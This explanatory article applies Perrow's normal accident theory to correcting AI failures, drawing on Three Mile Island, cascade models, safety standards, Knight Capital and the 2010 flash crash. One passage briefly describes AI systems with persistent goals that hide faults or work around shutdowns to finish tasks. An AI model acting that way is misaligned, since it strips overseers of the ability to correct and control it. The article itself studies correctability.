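# Tight coupling and interactive complexity as limits on correcting AI failures

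## What normal accident theory says about coupling and complexity

Normal accident theory is an account of why some technical systems have serious accidents even when the people who build and run them take care. The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed it after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, and set it out in full in *Normal Accidents* (1984, reissued in 1999). Perrow attributed the danger to two properties of the system as a whole: its parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned, and trouble in one part spreads quickly to the others. He called the resulting accidents "normal" because the potential for them is built into the system, though they may still be rare.

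Much of the worry about correcting AI systems concerns ones that might resist correction. The theory raises the question of whether a failure can develop faster than people can correct it even when nothing in the system resists, as with a pump or a program that forecasts electricity demand. If it can, removing troublesome goals from an AI system would not be enough to keep it correctable once a stock exchange, a power grid or a freight network depends on it. Most of the best-documented possible examples involved no modern AI. These include the trading loss at the firm Knight Capital in 2012, the "flash crash" of US share prices in 2010, and the blackouts of 2003 in North America and 2025 in Spain and Portugal. Like Three Mile Island, they are evidence about AI only by analogy.

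### Three Mile Island

In the reactor at Three Mile Island, water under high pressure carried heat from the core to steam generators, where water in a separate loop boiled into steam that drove the turbine. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding that separate loop stopped, probably because water had leaked into the air lines that worked some valves. The turbine shut down within two seconds and the reactor within eight, both as designed. Radioactive decay in the fuel kept producing about 6 percent as much heat as before the shutdown, so the core still needed cooling.

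Emergency pumps started, but a closed valve blocked each of their two lines. Two lights on the control panel showed that the valves were closed, but a maintenance tag covered one light and the operators missed the other. The steam generators boiled dry in under two minutes.

Meanwhile, a relief valve had opened to lower the pressure of the reactor's own water. It should have shut thirteen seconds into the accident, but it stuck open. The valve's indicator light showed only whether the valve was receiving an electrical signal, not whether it was open, so when the light went out, the operators concluded that the valve had closed. Reactor water poured through it for the next two hours and 22 minutes.

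The operators then turned a minor mishap into a meltdown by following their instruments and their training. The falling pressure had automatically started emergency pumps that injected about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators had no gauge for the water over the core. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that none had been needed because the vessel was always full in normal running. Instead, they judged the water level from the pressurizer, a tank above the reactor that regulates its pressure. The level there was rising, at first because water was coming in and heating up, and from about five and a half minutes into the accident because steam bubbles forming in the reactor were pushing water up into the tank. The operators took the high level to mean there was plenty of water. They had also been trained never to let the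 tank fill completely, because a full system is hard to control and can damage itself. So they shut off one injection pump and cut the other to less than a tenth of the original flow. An hour later the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam, and the crew turned those off too, as they had been trained to do. By 6:48 a.m. as much as two-thirds of the core may have been above the water.

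One clue was that the drain pipe below the relief valve was hot, but the valve had been leaking for weeks and the pipe always ran hot. About a hundred alarms went off within minutes. The radiation that escaped had no detectable health effects, according to the NRC.

The presidential commission that investigated the accident mainly blamed the operators. Perrow (1981), in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, argued that they were wrong only in hindsight, because they had to decide whether to cut the injection before anyone could know what kind of accident it was. The history of that decision supports Perrow. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same choice in 1977, but avoided serious harm because their reactor was running at 9 percent power. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer then wrote a memo urging the firm to warn other plants, but it stalled for months, partly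 because some of the firm's experts feared that leaving the injection on would overfill the system. After Three Mile Island, the firm told operators to leave it on. Within months that instruction proved dangerous at another plant, and the revised version was closer to the original instruction.

### Interactive complexity

Perrow counted four failures at Three Mile Island: the loss of the feed pumps, the closed valves, the stuck relief valve and its misleading indicator light. In the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* (2001), he wrote that the crew could easily have handled any one alone. Together they produced symptoms that matched no accident the crew knew.

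In an interactively complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. Perrow calls the opposite linearity. Linear interactions follow the expected sequence of production, or are at least visible when they depart from it. For example, a crane operator who sees the cable give way above a boiler knows what will happen next, although nobody planned it.

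Perrow's entry lists the features of a complex system. Its parts sit close together, and several subsystems depend on one shared component, so a single fault disables them all. Feedback loops run between stages, and controls interact. Operators have to infer the state of the process from gauges, and nobody fully understands the process. Substitutes for people and materials are hard to find. Designers often accept these features for efficiency. For example, a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another saves fuel, but it also links two stages that could otherwise fail separately.

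Physical closeness can connect parts of a system that are otherwise separate. Perrow's book gives the example of the tanker Dauntless Colocotronis, whose drawings would have shown no connection between its cargo and its engines. The ship was going up the Mississippi when it grazed a sunken wreck that some charts showed in the wrong place. The gash happened to open where a cargo tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, and leaked through a shaft seal into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The crew fought the fire with water hoses, which spread the oil.

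Complexity in this sense is a matter of degree, and it has little to do with how advanced the technology is. Linear interactions predominate in every system. *Book Review Normal Accidents*, an Ohio University course text on the 1984 edition, puts their share at perhaps 90 percent in complex systems and 99 percent in linear ones. In Perrow's account, the people in charge often cannot comprehend the complex interactions "for some critical period of time", and until that period ends, any action they take to correct a failure is partly a guess.

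### Tight coupling

In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part reaches others quickly, with little slack, delay or substitution in between. Perrow gives several tests for tight coupling. The process cannot wait while someone attends to it. Its steps must come in a fixed order, and the design allows only one way to reach the result. The system has few spare supplies, equipment or staff. Designers must build in any buffers (spare time, stock or capacity that absorbs a disturbance before it reaches the next part) beforehand, whereas people can often improvise them in a loosely coupled system.

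Some improvising is possible even under tight coupling. At Three Mile Island, the staff later kept water circulating with two pumps not designed for cooling a core. One soon failed, but the other ran for days.

Coupling can be measured by how quickly one failure leads to another. Perrow noted that the steam generators in this make of reactor could boil dry two or three minutes after losing their water supply, compared with 15 or 30 minutes in two designs from other firms. The faster design was commercially attractive because the reactor could keep running when the turbine stopped, which spared the owner expensive downtime. The manufacturer gave up that advantage after the accident.

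In his 1981 article, Perrow used "highly interactive" and "tightly coupled" almost as synonyms. His book *Normal Accidents* separates them. The distinction matters for correcting failures because coupling reduces the time available to act, while complexity increases the time people need to understand what is happening.

### Perrow's chart

Since the two properties can vary independently, Perrow arranged systems on a chart with four cells. One example from each:

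| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear plant |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line | University |

A failure halfway along an assembly line does not interact in surprising ways with a failure near the end. A university has many unexpected interactions, and Perrow thought it even values them, but it can find a substitute for an absent teacher, retract a bad decision, and let students take most courses in more than one order. Of the three, only a nuclear plant combines surprising interactions with fast propagation, and Perrow expected system accidents in systems with that combination.

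A dam's failures are easy to understand, but they may still be impossible to correct because nobody can isolate the failed part from the rest. Tight coupling can therefore prevent people from correcting a failure in time, even without interactive complexity. When the Teton dam in Idaho failed, a few hours' warning gave most people time to escape, but it wasn't enough to save the dam.

Perrow's placements of systems by coupling and complexity are his own judgments, and a system's position can change over time. Air traffic control, for example, is less tightly coupled than it once was. Separation rules and narrower routes put more room between aircraft, which leaves more time to correct mistakes.

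### System accidents and component failure accidents

Every accident in Perrow's scheme begins with the failure of a part. In a component failure accident, one or more failures are linked in a sequence that designers anticipated. In a system accident, which Perrow also calls a normal accident, several failures interact in a way that nobody anticipated.

A complex, tightly coupled plant can have accidents that are not system accidents. The Fermi reactor near Detroit partly melted in 1966 when a piece of zirconium, installed as an extra safety feature, tore loose and blocked the coolant. Perrow classed this as a component failure accident, even though the reactor was both complex and tightly coupled. He held the same view of most famous disasters. In the 2001 entry he denied that the Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl or Exxon Valdez accidents were truly system accidents, because designers, managers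 and workers had made large and avoidable mistakes in each. System accidents are a small minority even in the nuclear industry. *Book Review Normal Accidents* reports Perrow's rough estimates that US plants filed about 3,000 event reports a year, that a tenth of these described accidents (events that damaged at least a whole subsystem), and that 5 to 10 percent of the accidents were system accidents. That works out at 15 to 30 system accidents a year, nearly all of them harmless to the public.

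Perrow later narrowed the definition of a normal accident in *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012) to one in which everyone tries very hard to play safe but interacting failures cause an accident anyway. Three Mile Island does not fit this definition well. Perrow's 1981 article describes repairs left undone and three auxiliary pumps out of service in breach of federal rules, and in the 2001 entry Perrow concedes that the company's people did not seem to have tried very hard. Perrow answered that an accident would have happened eventually even if they had. Critics such as Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, find that too pessimistic.

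### Who should be in control

The two properties also require opposite ways of organising the people who run a system. Tight coupling calls for central control because events move fast and in a fixed order, leaving no time for consultation. Perrow also reasoned that only the top of the organisation has a complete view of the system's state. Complexity calls for decentralised control because small failures can interact in strange ways that only the operators close to them can understand, if anyone can. Those operators need the freedom to investigate and depart from the plan.

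A dam can be run with central control and a university without it, but a nuclear plant needs central and decentralised control at the same time. Perrow doubted that any organisation could provide both. He thought most risky systems were too centralised, partly because designers and managers like to keep power at the centre. He saw no clear solution short of massive redesign, which would make the systems less efficient.

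The dilemma also applies to automated systems. A central rule cuts off a misbehaving program quickly but doesn't identify the cause. An engineer who knows the program well may find the cause, but that could take an hour.

### What it means to correct an AI failure

Perrow counted banking and financial systems among those the theory covers, and in 2001 he added software failures to the list of newer risks. Others have since applied the theory to AI.

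Correction time is how long people take to detect an AI failure, diagnose it, decide what to do and act. The recovery window runs from the first fault until losses pass a stated limit or nobody can prevent them any longer. At Three Mile Island the crew took two hours and 22 minutes to stop the leak, and by then the top of the core was already out of the water. Containment, a more modest aim, means stopping a failure from spreading, whether or not anyone knows the cause. The crew stopped the leak by closing a backup valve. Accounts differ on whose idea it was, and in one version an operator gave, they closed it because they could think of nothing else to try.

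The AI in a system can take several forms, which fail differently. A learned component, such as a model that forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand, gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer, and it only produces an output. An AI agent carries out a chain of actions through tools or other systems. To rebook delayed freight, for example, it might check stock, query carriers and place orders. It can do considerable damage along the way, but it stops when someone interrupts it. A system with a persistent goal keeps pursuing that goal across situations, even against attempts to correct it, so it might hide a fault or work around a shutdown. The boundary between the last two is blurred, since an agent that works around an interruption to finish its task is already acting partly like a system with a persistent goal.

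Tight coupling and complexity can prevent people from correcting a failure even when the AI is a forecasting model or an agent that obeys every order to stop. The order may come too late, or go to the wrong part of the system because the people giving it have misread what is happening. The crew at Three Mile Island made this mistake when they throttled the pumps that were keeping the core cool.

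## How the time to correct a failure compares with the time it takes to spread

People can correct a failure in time only if they get through four steps before the recovery window closes:

time to detect + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to act < recovery window

The left side is the correction time. It starts when the fault occurs, so if nobody notices the fault for an hour, that hour counts. The time to act includes waiting for the system to respond, since a valve keeps leaking until it has closed. The four times add up because each step usually starts after the previous one ends, although a team can save some time by preparing a response while still diagnosing.

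The inequality holds for any kind of component, but the time people have to correct a failure depends heavily on the system around that component. People may have hours to catch a bad forecast of electricity demand if it goes into the next day's plan, but only seconds if it goes straight to an automatic trading program.

### How long the recovery window lasts

In the simplest case, the loss grows at a constant rate of r per second. After t seconds it is r × t, so the window for correcting the failure before the loss reaches a limit L is L/r seconds. Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute on average during its 2012 trading failure, and at that rate a firm that could afford to lose $100 million would have had ten minutes.

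Engineers who run online services use the same division to decide when an alarm should wake someone. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* gives the example of a service whose operators promise that 99.9 percent of requests will succeed over 30 days. The other 0.1 percent is the "error budget". If 1 percent of requests fail, the budget lasts three days, and in a total outage it lasts 43 minutes. If the operators promise 99.999 percent, a total outage uses up the budget in 26 seconds. That is shorter than the interval between readings in many monitoring systems, so the budget is gone before anyone can detect the fault. Google advises lowering the rate of loss in advance. If engineers first release a change to 1 percent of users, a total failure of the change takes 43 minutes to use up the budget instead of 26 seconds.

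Other failures speed up as they grow, because each failed part can bring down more. Suppose the loss starts at L₀ and grows exponentially at rate g, so that after t seconds it is L₀ × e^(gt). Setting this equal to the limit L and taking logarithms gives the window:

recovery window = ln(L/L₀) / g

A loss of 1 that doubles every 10 seconds has a growth rate of ln 2/10, or about 0.069 per second. It reaches 1,000 after 6.9/0.069, or about 100 seconds. A steady loss of 10 per second takes just as long, but the two respond differently to a larger buffer:

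| | Steady loss, 10 per second | Loss of 1, doubling every 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 1,000 | 100 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Limit of 2,000 | 200 seconds | 110 seconds |
| Limit of 1,000, growth rate halved | 200 seconds | 200 seconds |

If a loss grows exponentially and doubles every 10 seconds, a firm that sets aside twice as much capital gets only 10 more seconds to correct the failure. Slowing the spread works equally well whether the loss grows exponentially or at a constant rate.

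Exponential losses are also hard to notice early. Halfway through the 100 seconds, the loss is only 32, about 3 percent of the limit. An alarm set at 10 percent of the limit goes off after 66 seconds and leaves 33 seconds for the rest of the correction. Setting it at 1 percent would leave 66 seconds, but sensitive alarms often give false alarms. Google describes a simple alarm rule that could fire 144 times a day while the service still met its monthly target.

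A loss can't grow exponentially forever, because eventually little remains to be lost. The formula fits the early stage of a failure, which is also when a correction does the most good.

### Stopping a failure without diagnosing it

Containing a failure is faster than correcting it because containment doesn't require a diagnosis. Suppose people need 20 seconds to notice the doubling loss, five minutes to find its cause, 10 seconds to decide what to do and 5 seconds to act. A full correction takes 335 seconds, more than three times the window. Disconnecting the system without finding the cause takes 35 seconds, by which time the loss is about 11. The difference matters most where diagnosis is slow, as it often is for learned components, because people can seldom trace their errors to a readable line of code.

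In its 2024 guide for inspectors, *Early initiation of safety systems*, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives the example of a crane driver. The driver can react to an alarm quickly because only a few things can go wrong, the driver can see them, and the right response is always to stop the crane.

This works only if stopping is safe. *The Importance of Time*, an engineer's blog post from Analog Devices, notes that a motor-driven machine is usually safe when its motor is stopped, unless it is an aircraft in flight. At Three Mile Island, shutting down the reactor was not enough, because the crew still had to understand its condition to keep it cool.

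Nuclear plants have since adopted a partial remedy, symptom-based emergency procedures. These tell operators how to respond to readings such as falling pressure before they know which accident is happening. The operators still have to find the cause, but they can do so while the plant is stable.

### Corrections that arrive late

A late correction can do more harm than no correction. Suppose x is how far some quantity, such as the level in a tank, is from its target. At every step a controller removes a fraction k of the deviation it sees, but its reading is d steps old:

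x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−d)

Such a loop settles only if k is greater than 0 and less than 2cos(dπ/(2d+1)). Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of $x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0$* (where k stands for the delay), credits this result to Levin and May and to Kuruklis, and extends it to two linked quantities. The upper limit on k is 2 when the readings are current, 1 when they are one step old, about 0.62 when they are two steps old, and about 0.15 when they are ten steps old. When the delay is long, doubling it roughly halves the strongest safe correction.

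Suppose a deviation has stood at 10 for some time, and a controller removes 80 percent of the deviation it measures at each step. With current readings, the deviation falls to 2, then 0.4, then 0.08. With readings two steps old, it also falls to 2 at first, but the controller subtracts 8 twice more because it is still responding to the 10. The deviation swings to −15.6, then to 21.5, and the swings keep growing, whereas without the controller it would have stayed at 10.

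Each of those corrections was the right size for the reading that prompted it. Smaller corrections would avoid the swings, but they take longer to work, and a fast failure may not leave enough time. The equation doesn't account for foresight. An operator who knows that the readings don't yet reflect the last adjustment can wait before adjusting again, and engineers can design controllers that also allow for the delay.

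### How failures spread through networks

The growth rate g in the window formula depends on the branching ratio b, which is the average number of further failures each failure causes, and on how long each round of failures takes. If every failure causes two more and each round takes 10 seconds, the number of new failures doubles every 10 seconds, as in the example above. In general, g is ln(b) divided by the time per round. Operators can therefore lengthen the window by slowing each round or by lowering b, and if they get b below 1, the cascade dies out.

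A cascade can still be long when the ratio, b, is just below 1. One initial failure leads to an average of 10 failures in total when b is 0.9, and 100 when it is 0.99. When b is above 1, some cascades still die out, while the rest grow until no parts are left to fail. For example, if the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 1.1, about 82 percent of cascades die out. A system can therefore survive several small failures and still be capable of a total collapse.

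Some researchers have conjectured that power grids drift towards a ratio of 1, where blackouts of all sizes occur. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai model* (2020) notes that nobody has clearly explained how a grid would do this. The simplest branching model keeps the ratio, b, constant, but each failure in a real grid shifts load onto other lines and changes the chance of further failures.

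#### Thresholds

In 2002 the sociologist Duncan Watts published a model to explain how fads and rumours spread. Each node in a random network has its own threshold, and it fails (or adopts the fad) once the fraction of its neighbours that have done so exceeds that threshold. A failed node never recovers. With a threshold of a quarter, a node with three neighbours fails as soon as one of them does, while a node with ten neighbours fails only once three of them do.

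Watts asked when a single failure could set off a "global" cascade, one that reaches a sizeable share of even a very large network. In a random network where all nodes have the same threshold, this can happen roughly when the threshold is below 1 divided by the average number of neighbours, according to the review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014). One failed neighbour is then enough to bring down a typical node. *Dynamical Systems on Networks* (2014), a tutorial, derives Watts's condition by testing whether a tiny disturbance grows. It grows when the branching ratio, counting only the nodes that a single failure can topple, exceeds 1.

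Global cascades need a moderate number of connections. Failures in a very sparse network have no path to most nodes, and in a very dense one, a single failed neighbour is too small a share of a node's neighbours to make it fail. The network is less stable when the share of failed neighbours needed to make a node fail varies between nodes.

Whether dense connections protect a system depends on what each connection does. A bank that spreads its loans over many borrowers can absorb the loss of one. A factory that needs all its suppliers has no such protection, because each extra supplier is one more that can stop production. Researchers have used Watts's model to study contagion between financial firms.

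Watts's condition assumes an infinitely large network with few short loops. *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) simulated networks of 10,000 nodes and found that the whole network occasionally failed at settings where the condition ruled it out. A designer who relied on the condition to choose settings just outside the range where such failures are predicted could still see the whole network fail.

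#### Networks that depend on each other

In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) studied two networks that depend on each other. Their example was a power grid, whose stations need computers to control them, and a communication network, whose computers need electricity. In the model, each node depends on exactly one node in the other network and works only while it belongs to its own network's largest connected cluster.

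The cascade begins when some nodes in the first network fail at random, causing their partners in the second network to fail. The first network's remaining nodes may then split into separate clusters. Every node outside the largest cluster fails, and so does its partner. Those losses can split the second network in the same way, causing more failures in the first. The cascade stops when no more nodes are cut off.

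Two random networks of this kind need an average of at least 2.45 links per node to hold together, compared with 1 for a single network. With an average of four links, a single network keeps a large connected cluster until 75 percent of its nodes have failed at random. The interdependent pair collapses after the first network loses about 39 percent, according to Buldyrev and colleagues' formulas. The collapse is also abrupt. About 31 percent of the nodes still work after the cascade if the initial damage is just below that threshold, but practically none do if it is just above. A single network shrinks gradually, so its operators get more warning.

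A single network with a few heavily connected hubs withstands random failures well, but interdependence reverses this advantage because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other and fail with it. Among pairs of networks with the same average number of links, those whose links were more unevenly distributed were more fragile.

Cascades go through the most rounds when the initial damage is close to the critical amount, and such a collapse can look survivable for longer. Heavier damage brings the system down in fewer rounds, which leaves less time to intervene.

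These results depend on strict assumptions. A control centre with its own generator can outlast a blackout, and part of a grid can sometimes keep running after it separates from the rest. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin later found that weaker coupling makes the collapse gradual instead of abrupt (cited in *Modeling and Analysis of Cascading Failures in Interdependent Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2018).

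The models also measure time in rounds rather than seconds. *Computational Human Dynamics* (2019) makes a related criticism, that Watts's model focuses on near-instant cascades from a single trigger, although real adoption sometimes spreads in other ways. To get a recovery window from any of these models, an engineer has to find out how long a round takes. That might be seconds or less in a power grid, as in the Iberian collapse of 2025, or days in a supply chain.

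### Time limits in engineering standards

Several industries already require engineers to specify a recovery window and show that their safety systems can act within it. In chemical plants and refineries, this window is called the process safety time, the time between a failure in the process or its controls and the hazardous event that would follow if the safety system did not act. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a definition from an association of companies that use industrial equipment, adds that the safety system should be fast enough even in the worst case. The second edition of IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in these plants, added the term to its definitions.

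Much of the process safety time can pass before the safety system reacts. Pressure in a vessel, for example, has to rise from its normal level to the set point that triggers the system. The refining trade magazine PTQ, in its *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), separates this "time to trip" from the time left for the response. A plant with a process safety time of 60 seconds may have only 15 seconds to close a valve.

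The equivalent for cars is the fault tolerant time interval. ISO 26262, the safety standard for vehicle electronics, defines it as the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. Engineers have to show that the car can detect the fault and reach a safe state within that interval.

Measuring the interval is harder than defining it. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) reported that the standard gives very little guidance on how to identify the interval or divide it up. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) found that engineers could record when a fault occurred but still relied on subjective judgement to decide when the hazard began. A seemingly precise time limit may therefore depend on someone's estimate of when, for example, a drifting car becomes dangerous.

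The UK's nuclear regulator, ONR, expects a plant's automatic systems to keep it safe for about 30 minutes without help from the operators, so the response to any fault that could cause harm sooner should be automatic. In the safety case, the document arguing that the plant is safe, the owner may normally count on manual action only after those 30 minutes, even if the operators would be ready earlier. If they would need longer to detect the fault, diagnose it and plan a response, the longer time applies. They must then finish the task while the safety system can still start in time to make the plant safe.

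The 30 minutes are a design rule, and ONR acknowledges that the figure is not based on an analysis of how long operators need. The reasoning is that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an accident starts, when they are under stress and facing many alarms. For the same reason, operators should not be able to switch off a correctly responding safety system during this period. At Three Mile Island, for example, the crew cut the emergency water within minutes.

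Other bodies use similar figures but count from different points. ONR counts from when the operators get a signal, while the association of western European regulators counts from the event that starts the accident, which gives the operators less time if the signal is late. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant, where someone may have to walk to a valve.

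The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered new rules on operator timing in the 1980s. Its estimate in *Item B-17* assumed that trained operators would fail about once in 100 attempts in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later, compared with once in 10,000 for automatic controls. The NRC called the uncertainties in its analysis very large. It closed the matter in 2000 without new rules, citing improvements that included better training and symptom-based procedures.

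Automating the early response to a failure shortens the time needed to correct it, but automation can also shorten the time before the failure spreads. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argued in *A Stable Nuclear Future* that automation could have both effects in a military crisis. Automated systems that process information faster could give leaders more time to decide, but the pressure to fight at machine speed could make unintended escalation more likely.

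## Knight Capital and flash crashes in automated markets

Stock markets are a good place to compare correction time with the recovery window because exchanges timestamp every trade. After a serious failure, regulators can reconstruct how fast the damage grew and what people were doing as it grew.

### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital Americas, a broker based in New Jersey, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. For 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, one of its programs bought and sold shares that no customer had asked for, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, described the events in its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

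The program was a router that took a customer's "parent" order and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until it had bought or sold the right number of shares. The router once used a function called Power Peg, which had a counter that stopped the child orders when the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would keep sending child orders indefinitely if it was switched on.

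In July 2012 Knight rewrote part of the router so that its customers could join a new programme for small investors at the New York Stock Exchange. The programmers meant the new code to replace Power Peg, and they reused Power Peg's old flag, a yes-or-no marker that switches a function on. Knight loaded the new code onto its eight servers in stages, starting on 27 July. A technician missed one server, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check. The flag still switched on Power Peg on that server.

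None of these steps alone would have caused the disaster. If the counter had still worked, Power Peg would have stopped at the right number of shares, and if the programmers had chosen a new flag, it would never have started.

The first signs were 97 e-mails that an internal system sent to staff from about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, 89 minutes before the market opened. The e-mails named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, so staff generally did not read them, and nobody acted on them.

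Trading began at 9:30. Over the next 45 minutes, the router turned 212 small customer orders into millions of child orders, which produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the router did not receive that information.

Knight executed four million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,480 a second. By the end it held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. Together, these positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. The account that held them had a limit of $2 million, which they would have passed in about 0.8 seconds at that rate.

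That figure assumes the positions grew steadily and all went into the one account. They probably grew more slowly at first, when only one server was faulty, but even at an eighth of the average rate they would have passed the limit in under seven seconds. Nothing happened when they did, because Knight had not connected the limit to any control that could stop orders.

Senior staff saw the positions building up as soon as the market opened, but they were slow to find the cause. The monitoring screen did not display the limits and fell behind when volumes were high. The account also held positions from other sources, so staff could not quickly work out where the new ones came from. The router went on trading while the technology team looked for the fault. In one attempt to fix it, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Orders carrying the flag then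 activated the old Power Peg code on those servers too.

Knight could have contained the failure by disconnecting the router, even without knowing about Power Peg. If it had done so after five minutes, the unwanted positions would have been about $740 million at the average rate, and a proportional loss would have been about $50 million. The SEC faulted Knight for giving its technical staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, and found that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the episode. The speed of trading therefore explains the size of the loss better than it explains why the failure happened.

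### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Knight's trouble began in its own code, whereas in the 2010 flash crash many firms' programs reacted to one another, and investigators found no comparable software error behind it. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published a joint report nearly five months after the crash. An edited summary appears in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

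Worries about European government debt had pushed the Dow Jones index down about 2.5 percent by 2:30 that afternoon. Standing offers to buy the E-mini, a heavily traded futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual and automated selling, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell. This time the sale took about 20 minutes.

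High-frequency traders, whose programs trade rapidly and rarely hold positions for long, probably bought many of the first contracts. They built up a holding of about 3,300, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44. Too few longer-term buyers were there to take them, and the high-frequency firms began passing contracts back and forth among themselves. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half the total volume, while their combined holding rose by only about 200.

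This trading was dangerous because the selling program's speed depended on volume. High volume often means that there are plenty of buyers, but volume also rises when the same few contracts change hands many times. At 9 percent of volume, 27,000 contracts of such trading would add about 2,400 to the program's selling target for the next minute, although the high-frequency firms had bought only 200 more contracts than they sold. In those 15 seconds, standing offers to buy fell to about $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level, and the price dropped 1.7 percent. A five-second pause in E-mini trading ended the fall. The program kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising.

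The fall had meanwhile spread to shares, because arbitrage traders were buying the cheaper E-minis and selling the equivalent shares. Then buyers withdrew from individual stocks. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy had set their programs to pause after a sharp price move so that staff could consider whether the prices were errors, how much the firm had already lost, and whether some catastrophe had happened that they hadn't yet heard about. Many firms stopped trading altogether. Others switched to manual trading but could follow only some of their stocks, because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

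Pausing protected each firm, but the market relied on these firms to absorb selling, so when they paused together, sellers had almost nobody to sell to. Some orders reached "stub quotes", placeholder prices that dealers post far from the market price to meet a formal duty to quote. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later, according to Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin's *The Flash Crash* (2016). But the regulators' earlier *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) estimated that 86 percent of securities never fell as much as 10 percent below their 2:40 price.

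### The dispute over the cause

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash* (a different paper with the same main title), used records that identify the account behind every E-mini trade. They found that the 16 most active high-frequency accounts traded in the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before it. Those accounts and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, compared with the 75,000 on sale. The price could collapse without unusual behavior by the high-frequency firms, because they had never been willing to hold anything close to 75,000 contracts. The joint report drew partly on an early version of this study, so its agreement with the study is not independent confirmation.

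In 2015 US authorities accused Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means misleading other traders with orders one intends to cancel. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), Sarao admitted running a program for more than four hours in total on the day of the crash. It kept large sell orders a few price steps from the current price, and these orders made up 20 to 29 percent of the sell side of the E-mini market. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020), was sentenced to a year of home detention.

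The guilty plea does not settle what caused the crash. Sarao's program had cancelled its orders by 2:40, just before the steepest fall. Aldrich and colleagues examined the full order record, timed to the millisecond, and found little or no relationship between orders as far from the current price as Sarao's and later price movements. They judged it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash and found the joint report's explanation consistent with the data, but they could not rule out that some trading programs had reacted to the spoof orders.

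The same authors noticed that trade reports for the main S&P 500 fund arrived later and later as the crash began. The recovery started soon after the delay reached 90 seconds, when the data feed began to label late trades as delayed. Stale prices may have driven traders away, or they may have been just a by-product of heavy trading. Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (2019) offers suggestive evidence for another cause, a breakdown in the arbitrage that normally connects buyers in one market with sellers in another.

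The steep fall lasted about four and a half minutes, and specialists with detailed trading records still disagreed about its cause years later. Nobody trading that afternoon could have diagnosed it in time, but the pause in E-mini trading did not depend on anyone knowing the cause.

### Price jumps too fast for people

Some market failures are over before a person can notice them. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched US stock prices from 2006 to 2011 for moves in which the price ticked at least ten times in one direction without reversing and changed by more than 0.8 percent, all within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520, or more than ten per trading day across all the stocks. They noted that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, and that in many activities people need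 about a second to notice a cue and react.

The sizes of events lasting more than a second followed a power law, in which each doubling in size cuts the number of events by the same factor. This pattern broke down when the researchers included shorter events, starting at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 milliseconds for upward spikes. They inferred that programs alone set the price below these durations.

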